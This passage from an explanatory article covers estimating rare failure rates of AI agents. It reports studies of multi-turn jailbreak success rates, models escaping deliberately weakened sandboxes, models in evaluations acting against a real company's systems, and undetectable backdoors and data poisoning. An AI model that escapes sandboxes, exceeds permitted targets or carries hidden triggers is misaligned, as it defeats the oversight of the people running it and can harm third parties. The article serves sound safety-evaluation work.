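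A set of pairs also does not give a failure rate, because the 15 tests include common and absurd combinations in proportions unrelated to live use. When a test fails, the company can make that combination a stratum, test it properly and look up its share of live use.

### How far results move with the condition

Several tests from 2026 show how much a safety result can depend on the condition. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared two kinds of attack on 15 commercial models for the network company Cisco. In a single-turn attack, the attacker sends one prompt and gets one reply. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, playing a role or working up to it gradually. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. These are the success rates for some of the models:

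| Model | Single-turn attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks about twelve times as safe as Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but Nova 2 Lite has the best result of all 15 models on multi-turn attacks. Which of the two is safer against attack therefore depends on how often each kind of attack occurs. Weighting the two columns by those frequencies gives an overall rate, which on these figures is better for Nova 2 Lite when more than about 65% of attacks are multi-turn.

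The two Grok rows are for the same model with one setting changed. Turning reasoning on, so that the model works through a problem before answering, roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. If a company tested with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money, the test would no longer cover the system in use.

The attacks came in conversations of about five attempts each, and attempts within a conversation are probably not independent. But even if each conversation counted as one trial, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's multi-turn figure would be about 9 points, much less than its 22-point rise. A bigger problem is that the two columns use different attacks. A multi-turn attacker could always open with the best single prompt, so if the attacks were equally strong, the multi-turn rate should never be lower. For all three Amazon models it was much lower, so the gap between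 the columns must reflect the choice of attacks as well as the number of turns.

Conley and Chang also say that their team deliberately included prompts with a high success rate, and that the results do not estimate how common such failures are in real use. The team tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add. Chang told Help Net Security, for its report *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such safeguards reduce the risk without eliminating it, which may well be true, but the study didn't measure their effect. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

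Failures can also depend on the interface. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes pilot tests in which the model operated a graphical interface, clicking and typing in ordinary programs. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports that the model also kept accounts for a criminal gang. In these tests, Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions", and concluded that its usual safety training probably works less well with graphical interfaces. The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results in the same environment. A tester who used only a chat window could have made the same requests repeatedly and seen refusals.

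A few sentences of instruction can also make failures much rarer. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks inside a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. They deliberately weakened each sandbox and left something useful outside it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's summary of more than 1,700 such scenarios. Recent models looked outside the sandbox, tried to get out or succeeded in getting out 21 to 32% of the time. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the figure fell to about 2% or less. Both rates come from scenarios built to tempt the model, so neither predicts behavior in ordinary work, but a company choosing how to deploy an agent can learn a lot from the difference.

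### Designing the conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a post from 13 November, gives advice on designing such tests, based on the company's experience rather than an experiment. It starts from the observation that a claim about safety "is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Business Standard, the post recommends that testers begin with a clearly defined question and know whether they want to observe how a model behaves or find out whether some change caused it to behave differently. It also recommends that psychologists, biologists and other specialists help choose realistic situations and decide what a good answer looks like. The test data should be new and varied, because a model may have seen older questions in training.

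The post emphasizes long conversations. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". In its example, a user claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner and gradually reveals a plan for a romance scam, though each question may look harmless on its own. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user, so that the conversation can develop differently each time, and fails the tested model if it replies inappropriately at any point.

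The failure rate can be much higher for whole conversations than for single replies. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being bad, about 9.6% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one bad reply. A company that tests single replies and applies that failure rate to whole conversations could understate how often conversations fail by a factor of almost ten.

An AI model playing the user can produce thousands of varied conversations, but they will vary in the ways that the model's output typically does. They may miss things real customers do, such as pasting in half an email, changing their minds or writing in two languages at once. The company still needs the operational profile to decide how many conversations of each kind to simulate, and some real transcripts to check that the simulated ones resemble them.

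The post also recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers. Otherwise, the refund agent could get a perfect safety score by refusing every refund. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a new safety index that likewise scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one by Artificial Analysis that checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The weights in any such index will rarely match a particular company's traffic. An index can help a company shortlist models, but to estimate a failure rate, the company needs the separate results, reweighted for its own use.

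### Failures that cluster in a few set-ups

Reweighting works only if the tester records the feature that matters. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three break-ins among the company's 141,006 test runs. They involved six runs, or 1 in 23,500, but few runs had a risk near that average. All six used one outside partner's environments, and the instructions wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. Four of the six were runs of the same exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real website.

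The company's later assessment shows how much runs that are unlikely to fail can lower such an average. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, again in an exercise built by the same partner. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets and ran it 150 times on each of several models. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%.

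Mythos 5 belongs to a group of models with an incident rate of 1 in 69 million, yet it misbehaved 82% of the time in one kind of test. The 82% is no better than the incident rate as a general forecast, because an AI auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models that misbehaved thought at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use, so it cannot calculate how much failures under those conditions add to the overall failure rate.

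Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Listing individual features and then pairing each with every other would have produced this combination if anyone had listed both features.

Once testers have found a failure, they can change one feature of the scenario at a time to learn which features matter. Anthropic went back to a point where Claude Opus 4.7 had found the real company and reran the model from there with small edits. Without edits, the model acted against the company's systems in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and those remaining cases were mostly harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. For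 this model, testers should therefore vary what the instructions say about permission before trying to make the target look more real. With Mythos 5, Anthropic varied the signs that the internet was real. Clearer signs made no meaningful difference to the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The refund company could make the same mistake with its own set-ups. Suppose the agent will run on 40 national websites, and one has an outdated copy of the refund rules. If the company runs all 10,000 tests on one site chosen at random, it has a 1 in 40 chance of choosing the faulty site. If it runs 250 tests on each site, it is certain to include the faulty one. When the fault is in the set-up, the sample size that matters is the number of set-ups tested, however many conversations each one gets.

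### Situations nobody has listed

Every profile omits some types of conversation, and a simple calculation can estimate their share of live traffic. Alan Turing devised it during his wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The company takes 10,000 live conversations and sorts them into types, perhaps by product, request, payment method and language. It then counts the types that appear exactly once. If there are 120, the Good-Turing estimate is that 120/10,000, or 1.2%, of live traffic belongs to types missing from the sample.

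This works because each conversation can be compared with the other 9,999. Its type is missing from them only if that type appeared once in the full 10,000. This is true of 120 conversations, so the next customer should bring a new type about 1.2% of the time. The margin of error depends partly on how many types appear exactly twice. With 40 such types, a formula by the statistician Warren Esty gives a 95% range of about 0.9% to 1.5%.

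For an agent with a million conversations a month, 1.2% is 12,000 conversations. If the company wrote all of its tests from the list of known types, none of the tests would resemble these conversations. Even if the agent handled every listed type perfectly, a failure rate of 1 in 10 on the unlisted types would mean 1,200 bad refunds a month, nearly as many as it makes now. Tests drawn at random from live traffic cover unlisted types better, since they include them in roughly the proportion in which they occur.

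The estimate doesn't identify the missing types, or measure how often the agent fails on them or how much harm a failure would do. It also depends on how finely the company sorts its conversations. If the company ignored language, many of the 120 single cases would merge into larger types and the estimate would drop, even though the customers would be just as varied. A useful sorting separates conversations that the agent might handle differently, but the company may not know in advance which conversations those are.

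More seriously, the calculation assumes that the next conversation comes from the same mix as the sample. Suppose the company starts selling travel next month and 5% of conversations are about cancelled flights. The share of conversations that are of unseen types would rise to about 6%, but the old sample would still give an estimate of 1.2%.

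## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Testers can search for failures deliberately instead of waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. The refund company could pay people to try to talk its agent into forbidden refunds, or have an AI model make thousands of attempts and keep refining the ones that come closest. If one attempt works, the company knows that the agent can fail, but not how often it will fail with customers. If 40 of 20,000 attempts succeed, the rate of 1 in 500 mostly reflects the attackers' skill and persistence.

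*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) treats finding a failure and estimating the failure rate as separate tasks because they call for different strategies. Someone who only wants to find a failure should repeatedly test the situation in which the system is most likely to fail. Someone who wants the rate has to test every kind of situation in which the system can fail and keep track of how heavily they oversampled each one. Oversampling each situation in proportion to the square root of its failure chance gives the most precise estimate. A situation with a 1 in 4 chance of failure should therefore get 5 times as many tests as an equally common situation with a 1 in 100 chance, even though failure is 25 times as likely.

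The team, at DeepMind, tested programs that drove a simulated car and programs that kept a simulated human body standing. A failure was a collision with a wall or a fall. To guide the tests, they trained a neural network to predict which starting situations would lead to failure, using records from earlier, clumsier versions of the same programs. These are the numbers of test runs, with medians over five programs in the first two columns:

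| Task | Finding one failure, random tests | Finding one failure, guided tests | Estimating the rate, random tests | Estimating the rate, guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

An estimate counted as successful if it was within a factor of three of the true rate, and the last two columns give the runs needed to succeed 95% of the time. For the standing task, guidance reduced the runs needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the runs needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The program had learned to stand in about 300,000 runs, and random testing needed more than that to estimate its failure rate.

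Guided tests also helped the team choose between 50 versions of the standing program. Random tests found no failures in 36 of them, so they couldn't be used to rank those 36. The guided tests identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one the team would have chosen from random tests.

All of this assumes that the final version's failures are related to those of earlier versions. The refund company could train a similar predictor on its prototypes' conversations, but the predictor would help with Fault B only if a prototype had also mishandled gift cards or foreign currencies.

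### When a search finds nothing

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which restarted the program from every situation that had made it fail during training. For one of the five standing programs, this search found no failures, so the search alone could not distinguish it from a program that never falls. The program had learned to cope with those situations, but it still fell at least once in 180,000 runs.

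A search that finds nothing can support a numerical estimate only if the tester knows how often the search finds faults that exist. One way to measure this is to plant faults. An engineer at the refund company could make 20 copies of the agent and give each a secret fault. One copy might accept late returns whenever the customer mentions a funeral, and another might ignore the receipt rule for orders written in Danish. The testers then search each copy as they would the real agent, with the same time and tools, and without knowing what the engineer did.

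Suppose the testers find 18 of the 20 faults. The best estimate of the search's detection rate is 90%, and the company can be 95% confident that it is at least 72% for faults like these. If the company initially thought there was a 50% chance that the real agent had such a fault, a clean search would reduce that probability to 9% if the detection rate is 90%, or to 22% if it is 72%. If the testers had found only 2 of the 20, a clean search would reduce the probability only to 47%.

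These percentages are about whether a fault exists. They do not limit how often customers would run into a fault that the search missed.

The main weakness of this method is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. Engineers plant faults they can think of, and testers are likely to think of the same ones. Reporting the detection rate separately for each kind of fault helps. If a search finds all 12 faults that have a single trigger and 6 of the 8 that need two features together, its overall detection rate is 90%. Its rate for the second kind, which includes Fault B, is 75%, based on only eight examples.

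Researchers can test a method for measuring rates on events with known probabilities, which serve the same purpose as planted faults. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, built a set of more than 300 rare language-model outputs and independently estimated their probabilities, which were as low as 1 in a billion. They then ran a rival method, which explores possible outputs by making small changes to earlier ones. It found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Without the independent estimates, a user might have taken this result as evidence that the model was safe.

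### Importance sampling

Importance sampling combines a targeted search with an estimate of the ordinary failure rate. The tester makes failures more common, then gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. Stratified sampling does this for whole groups of conversations, whereas importance sampling calculates a weight for each test.

Suppose fault A, which causes 1 bad refund in 20,000 conversations, arises in two ways. The agent misreads the delivery date in 4 of every 100,000 conversations, and it forgets a clause of the refund rules in 1 of every 100,000. The company builds a skewed copy of the agent that makes both mistakes far more often, and runs the copy 1,000 times.

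From the token probabilities, the company can calculate how likely any transcript was under the copy and how likely it would have been under the real agent. The weight of a failure is the real agent's probability divided by the copy's:

| Mistake | Chance in the real agent | Chance in the copy | Weight | Failures in 1,000 runs | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the date | 0.00004 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 200 | 0.04 |
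| Forgets a clause | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |

The weighted total is 0.05. Dividing by the 1,000 runs gives 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, which is the correct rate. The margin of error is about 11% either way. Ordinary testing would need about 6.7 million conversations to be as precise.

The method can also fail badly without any visible sign. Suppose the company builds a different copy that forgets the clause 5% of the time but misreads the date only once in a million conversations. This could happen if the copy tends to approve refunds before looking at the date. In 1,000 runs, the company sees about 50 forgotten clauses, each with a weight of 0.0002, and estimates a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, which is five times too low.

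In about 1 of every 1,000 repeats of this experiment, the copy would misread a date. That failure would have a weight of 0.00004 divided by 0.000001, which is 40, and would raise the estimate to 4%, or 800 times the true rate. The average of the estimates over all the repeats equals the true rate, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But the company runs the experiment only once, and there is a 99.9% chance that its estimate will be too low.

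A common safeguard is to check whether a few large weights dominate the result. Here the check would pass, because the 50 failures all have the same weight and the sample contains no failure with the large weight. Yang and colleagues warn of this problem in their own method: "These observed weights cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths." If the copy could never misread a date, the estimate would be too low even with unlimited runs.

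They advise skewing the model broadly. A copy that favours approving refunds of any kind will produce many legitimate refunds, which waste some runs but do no other harm, but one that favours approving refunds after a sad story will miss every bad refund that arises another way.

Another protection is to keep running some ordinary tests. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes this approach for robots, drones and ships. DNV first trains a statistical model to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, choosing new tests near the boundary because they are the most informative. It then draws some tests from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation. Finally, it weights the results and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, for example at 99.9% confidence.

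DNV reports more stable estimates and tighter bounds than random testing gave in two case studies, a car's adaptive cruise control and a small drone. The cruise-control failures lay in a small region near the edge of the conditions that a simplified model had marked as safe. A tester can describe driving conditions with a few numbers, such as speed and distance, and use them to mark where the safe conditions end. Conversations can't be described with such a short list of measurements, so this first step would be much harder for a chatbot. DNV also says its guarantee holds only if the simulator matches the real system and the description of normal operation is right.

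Mixing in ordinary tests limits the damage from a bad skew, but the tests can still miss failures that the skewed copy rarely or never produces. If the refund company ran the real agent for half of its 1,000 tests and calculated the weights for the mixture, no weight could exceed 2. One misread date could then add at most 0.2 percentage points to the estimate instead of 4, but the chance of seeing one would still be only about 2%. If the skewed copy never produces a particular failure, only the 500 ordinary tests can reveal it, and 500 clean tests support an upper limit of about 1 in 167 on its rate.

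### Rare outputs from language models

Estimating how often an output occurs can be easier than finding an example of it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe a model that calculates the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one chosen code, but its probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave as if they were random. (A search from outside the model would not find a trigger hidden this way.) Wu and Hilton therefore wanted methods that estimate a probability without finding an example.

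Wu and Hilton tested four methods for estimating how often random text of a given type, such as Python code or Spanish words, would make a small language model choose a particular next token. The models had one, two or four layers. The true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton had measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of text, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would almost always have found nothing.

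Two of the methods used importance sampling. They calculated how changing each input token would affect the target token's score and used this to move towards inputs more likely to produce that token. Another method used activations, the numbers a model computes internally to produce its output. It split each run's activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent, so 65,536 real samples could yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but splitting and recombining activations also worked better than random sampling.

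Later work on the same test makes importance sampling look less dependable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula that turned zeros into small positive numbers, but they had fitted the formula to the true probabilities, which a tester with a real system doesn't have.

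Recombining activations avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu propose a third approach that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. An event with a 1 in a billion chance, for example, could be split into nine successive steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance. This method's estimates were less biased overall, but the errors varied more from token to token and included some severe underestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the recombination method scored better. That seems the right way to score a safety test, since an overestimate leads to more testing and an underestimate may lead to a release.

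These experiments dealt with single tokens from tiny models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to complete answers from models with up to 14 billion parameters. They changed each model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, collected harmful answers from the altered model, and reweighted them to estimate how often the original model would produce such answers. The estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

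The study also shows that a single run per prompt misses many rare failures. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 random runs of each request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, a difference between the models that the single-run test did not reveal.

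Rewording had an even larger effect. For one request, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. An estimate for one prompt may therefore be a very poor guide to the risk when someone asks for the same thing in other words.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates only on requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary runs, so the check doesn't cover their smallest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion. The method also needs a judge that recognises harmful answers and access to the model's internal workings, which outside assessors often lack.

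Yang and colleagues provide a better check for very low rates, because they had independent estimates of the probabilities. Their method retrains the model to produce the rare event more often, then reweights the results to correct for the retraining. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in one of their three groups, it needed on average less than 1/800 of the computing that ordinary sampling would have used. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeats had an error no larger than a factor of about 16, on average. If the estimate is 1 in 100 million, the true rate could therefore be about 1 in 6 million. Over the refund company's 12 million conversations a year, the estimated rate would mean about one bad refund every eight years, and the higher rate about two a year. The larger of their two models had 2.6 billion parameters, so the method has yet to be shown to work on systems of the size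 that companies now release.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Importance sampling estimates the chance of failure for a fixed prompt or a fixed mix of inputs. A developer may also want to forecast failures when users send a thousand times as many prompts as the test contained. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases such forecasts on elicitation probabilities, which are the chances that individual prompts produce a failure. A test that records only whether each prompt failed would seldom distinguish a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure from one with a 1 in a trillion chance. The paper's method measures how quickly the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of prompts grows, and extends that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

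The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The logarithms are natural. A higher score means a more dangerous prompt. A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37. Scores can take any value, so a straight line through them never gives a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the fraction of prompts with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, identifies three shapes that the upper end of a distribution can approach. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of S becomes a straight line at high scores:

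log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

To forecast, let Q(n) be the score that only 1 in n prompts exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so

−log n = aQ(n) + b, which gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper prints log n − b in this last formula, which appears to be a slip, since it doesn't follow from the line before. Converting the score back into a probability gives

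−log p = e^(−Q(n)) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Because a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that the top 1% of prompts in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. Continuing the pattern gives:

| Number of prompts | −log p | Forecast for the worst prompt |
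|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Here a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5. Using the sign as printed would change the forecast for 10,000 prompts from 0.2% to 99%.

The worst prompt accounts for only part of the risk. If users send 100,000 different prompts once each, the chance of at least one failure in this example is roughly 10%, because the smaller failure probabilities of many other prompts add up. Jones and colleagues also found that the combined risk could be high even when no single prompt was very dangerous.

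The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers calculated the probability that the model under test would respond to each request with one particular harmful sentence. Calculating this probability takes a single pass through the model, so they could measure very small probabilities without sampling responses.

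Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made from a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been very large. Larger tests generally gave better forecasts.

Forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time when the team fitted a line to the top ten scores. For comparison, the team also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, and those forecasts were too low 72% of the time, evidently because typical requests are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

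Calculating the probability of one exact sentence takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the worst request would have an elicitation probability above 50%. Sampling takes a lot of compute here, because 100 runs of a request can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from zero.

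Importance sampling can estimate those small probabilities. Angell and colleagues used it on 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests and found that the estimates for 30% of them predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well. This test was fairly easy because they split the set at random, so rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides, and because the larger group was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one.

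The forecasts depend on test prompts and live prompts coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested the effect of increasing the number of prompts, not of changing their distribution. Attackers who learn from each refusal change the distribution, and so do customers who find new uses for a product. Replaying real conversations can bring the test closer to live use, but only for the kinds of use that have already occurred. The forecasts also covered deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the range anyone has checked.

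### What the refund company could have found

Fault A has the same 1 in 20,000 chance of appearing in every conversation, so the company doesn't need to forecast how the highest risk grows with the number of conversations. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, it can estimate the rate from about a thousand runs of a well-made copy of the model, skewed to produce the fault more often. Multiplying that rate by its monthly traffic of a million conversations gives an estimate of 50 bad refunds a month.

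The trend method would miss Fault B, which raises the elicitation probability in one step from 1 in 20,000 to about a half. There is a 90% chance that none of the original 10,000 test conversations contains the trigger. In that case, the ten highest scores would all reflect Fault A, and the company would forecast 50 bad refunds a month, although Faults A and B together cause 1,050. If the company drew its test conversations from live traffic instead, about 20 would contain the trigger, and it would see Fault B without extrapolating.

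A search that tries unusual combinations of payment method and currency could also find Fault B. To estimate how often customers would encounter it, the company would have to weight the results by how often each combination occurs in live use, as with stratified sampling.

None of these methods can reveal Fault C while every run stops at step 50, because its elicitation probability up to that point is zero. But if the engineer had planted some faults that begin at step 200, the testers would have found none of them, and the company would have learned that its search could not detect such faults.

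## Hidden triggers and the limits of testing from outside

A tester can find a trigger only by trying an input that contains it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester's estimate can be when none of the inputs tried contain the trigger. Most of his results are about black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. In white-box testing, the tester also inspects the system's internal workings.

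He uses four quantities, shown here with their values for Fault B:

| Symbol | Meaning | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Chance that a test conversation contains the trigger | 1 in 100,000 |
| δ | Chance that a live conversation contains the trigger | 1 in 500 |
| L | Extra chance of failure when the trigger is present | 0.5 |
| m | Number of test conversations | 10,000 |

### Two agents with the same transcripts

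An agent that never gives a forbidden refund and an agent whose only fault is Fault B behave identically in any conversation without the trigger. Suppose the company tests one of them without knowing which it has. If none of the 10,000 conversations contains the trigger, either agent was equally likely to produce the transcripts, so they don't help the company tell which one it tested. The chance that no conversation contains the trigger is (1 − ε)^m, or about 90%.

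The company now has to estimate the live failure rate. The right answer is 0 for the safe agent and δL for the faulty one, which is 0.001, or 1,000 bad refunds a month. The smallest possible error follows in three steps:

1. An estimate on the wrong side of the halfway point is off by at least δL/2, or 500 refunds a month.
2. If the transcripts fit both agents equally well, any rule for choosing a side is wrong half the time, averaged over the two agents.
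3. The transcripts fit both agents equally well with probability at least (1 − ε)^m.

Multiplying these together gives

average error ≥ (δL/2) × (1/2) × (1 − ε)^m = (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

For Fault B, this is 0.00025 × 0.905, or about 0.00023, which means about 230 bad refunds a month. Whatever statistical method the company uses, its expected error will be at least that large for one of the two agents.

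The proof understates the tester's error because it counts no error when the estimate falls on the correct side. A company that always guessed 500 refunds would be off by 500 with either agent, but the proof counts only half of that. Counting the full error doubles the bound to about 450 refunds a month.

The bound describes the worse of the two cases and doesn't measure how likely that case is. A company with good reason to think its agent is safe could guess zero and would probably be right. But if it had the faulty agent, it would be wrong by 1,000 refunds a month, and it would usually find no sign of the fault in the transcripts.

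More testing helps only once the trigger starts to turn up:

| Test conversations | Expected number with the trigger | Smallest possible error, in refunds a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 226 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 92 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.01 |

By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, the company needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the trigger never occurs in tests, perhaps because the model can detect them, ε is zero and the bound stays at δL/4 however large the test is.

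### When the tester chooses the questions

That result assumes a tester who draws conversations at random from a fixed mix. A good tester follows up on odd replies and tries inputs outside that mix. Srivastava's second result covers such a tester, who may choose each input after reading all the earlier replies.

To defeat such a tester, Srivastava imagines a trigger with no pattern. A scrambling function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε set off the failure. The reply to one input gives no hint about which others are triggers. Each new input therefore has the same chance ε of being a trigger, however cleverly the tester chooses it, and the chance of finding one in m attempts is at most mε. The two-agent argument then gives a smallest possible error of

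(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With Fault B's values for ε, L and m, this comes to about one refund a month, compared with 230 before. The new bound is weaker because it contains ε where the old one had δ. Customers are no more likely than testers to hit a trigger with no pattern, so on average it also appears in live conversations at the rate ε. A tester who can try anything can still miss a trigger that is common in use only if something in the live setting supplies it and the tester cannot construct it.

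Fault B doesn't meet the second condition. Anyone can write a test conversation with a gift card and a foreign currency, and the 75 runs that covered every pair of settings would almost certainly have exposed the fault. The bound of 230 refunds applies to a company that keeps sampling its usual mix. The same is true of one of Srivastava's examples, a driverless car that was tested on few snowy roads and bought by someone in a snowy region. The manufacturer could solve that problem by testing the car in snow.

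Cryptography can provide triggers that meet both conditions. Srivastava shows that, under a standard but unproven assumption, a model could misbehave on every live input without testers being able to tell. A tester with realistic computing power who saw only inputs and outputs, and could not compute the trigger, could not do appreciably better than guess whether the model was safe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, that nobody can feasibly detect from outside. For some kinds of model, nobody can feasibly detect it even with the weights and training data.

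### Faults that nobody planted

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, and he says that its worst-case models may not resemble typical trained ones. His first bound requires a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use, which can easily happen. It also requires the faulty model to behave exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent, which seems less plausible for a fault that arises by accident.

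There is some evidence that ordinary training can produce triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme on hidden backdoors funded by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme found that models often develop "natural Trojans" by learning a wrong shortcut from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass. In an exploratory analysis, one image classifier's performance on military facilities was markedly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning.

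A tester who never sorted the pictures by time of day would miss that, but one who recorded the time could find the pattern by trying different windows, as the researchers did. This kind of trigger is hidden only from people who haven't thought of the relevant feature. Triggers with no pattern are much harder to find. There is little evidence either way for language models. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural Trojans in them, and their own experiments on the subject used models that someone had deliberately poisoned.

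*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that training on examples would produce the worst cases. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the bad response, and the model has to use those examples to learn the rule for recognising triggers. A defender who knows the training method and has as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, so the attack fails.

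Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret rule depended on a single hidden position in the input, the attacker and the defender succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because the attacker tampers with the random choices made during training.

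Kaneko did not study accidental faults, but a model that picks up a bad habit from its data also has to learn when to apply it. A patternless trigger therefore seems unlikely to arise by accident. This helps a tester less than it helps Kaneko's defender, who starts with examples of the trigger. The tester's problem is finding the first example, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make this hard by keeping triggers sparse.

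### Audits of models with planted behaviours

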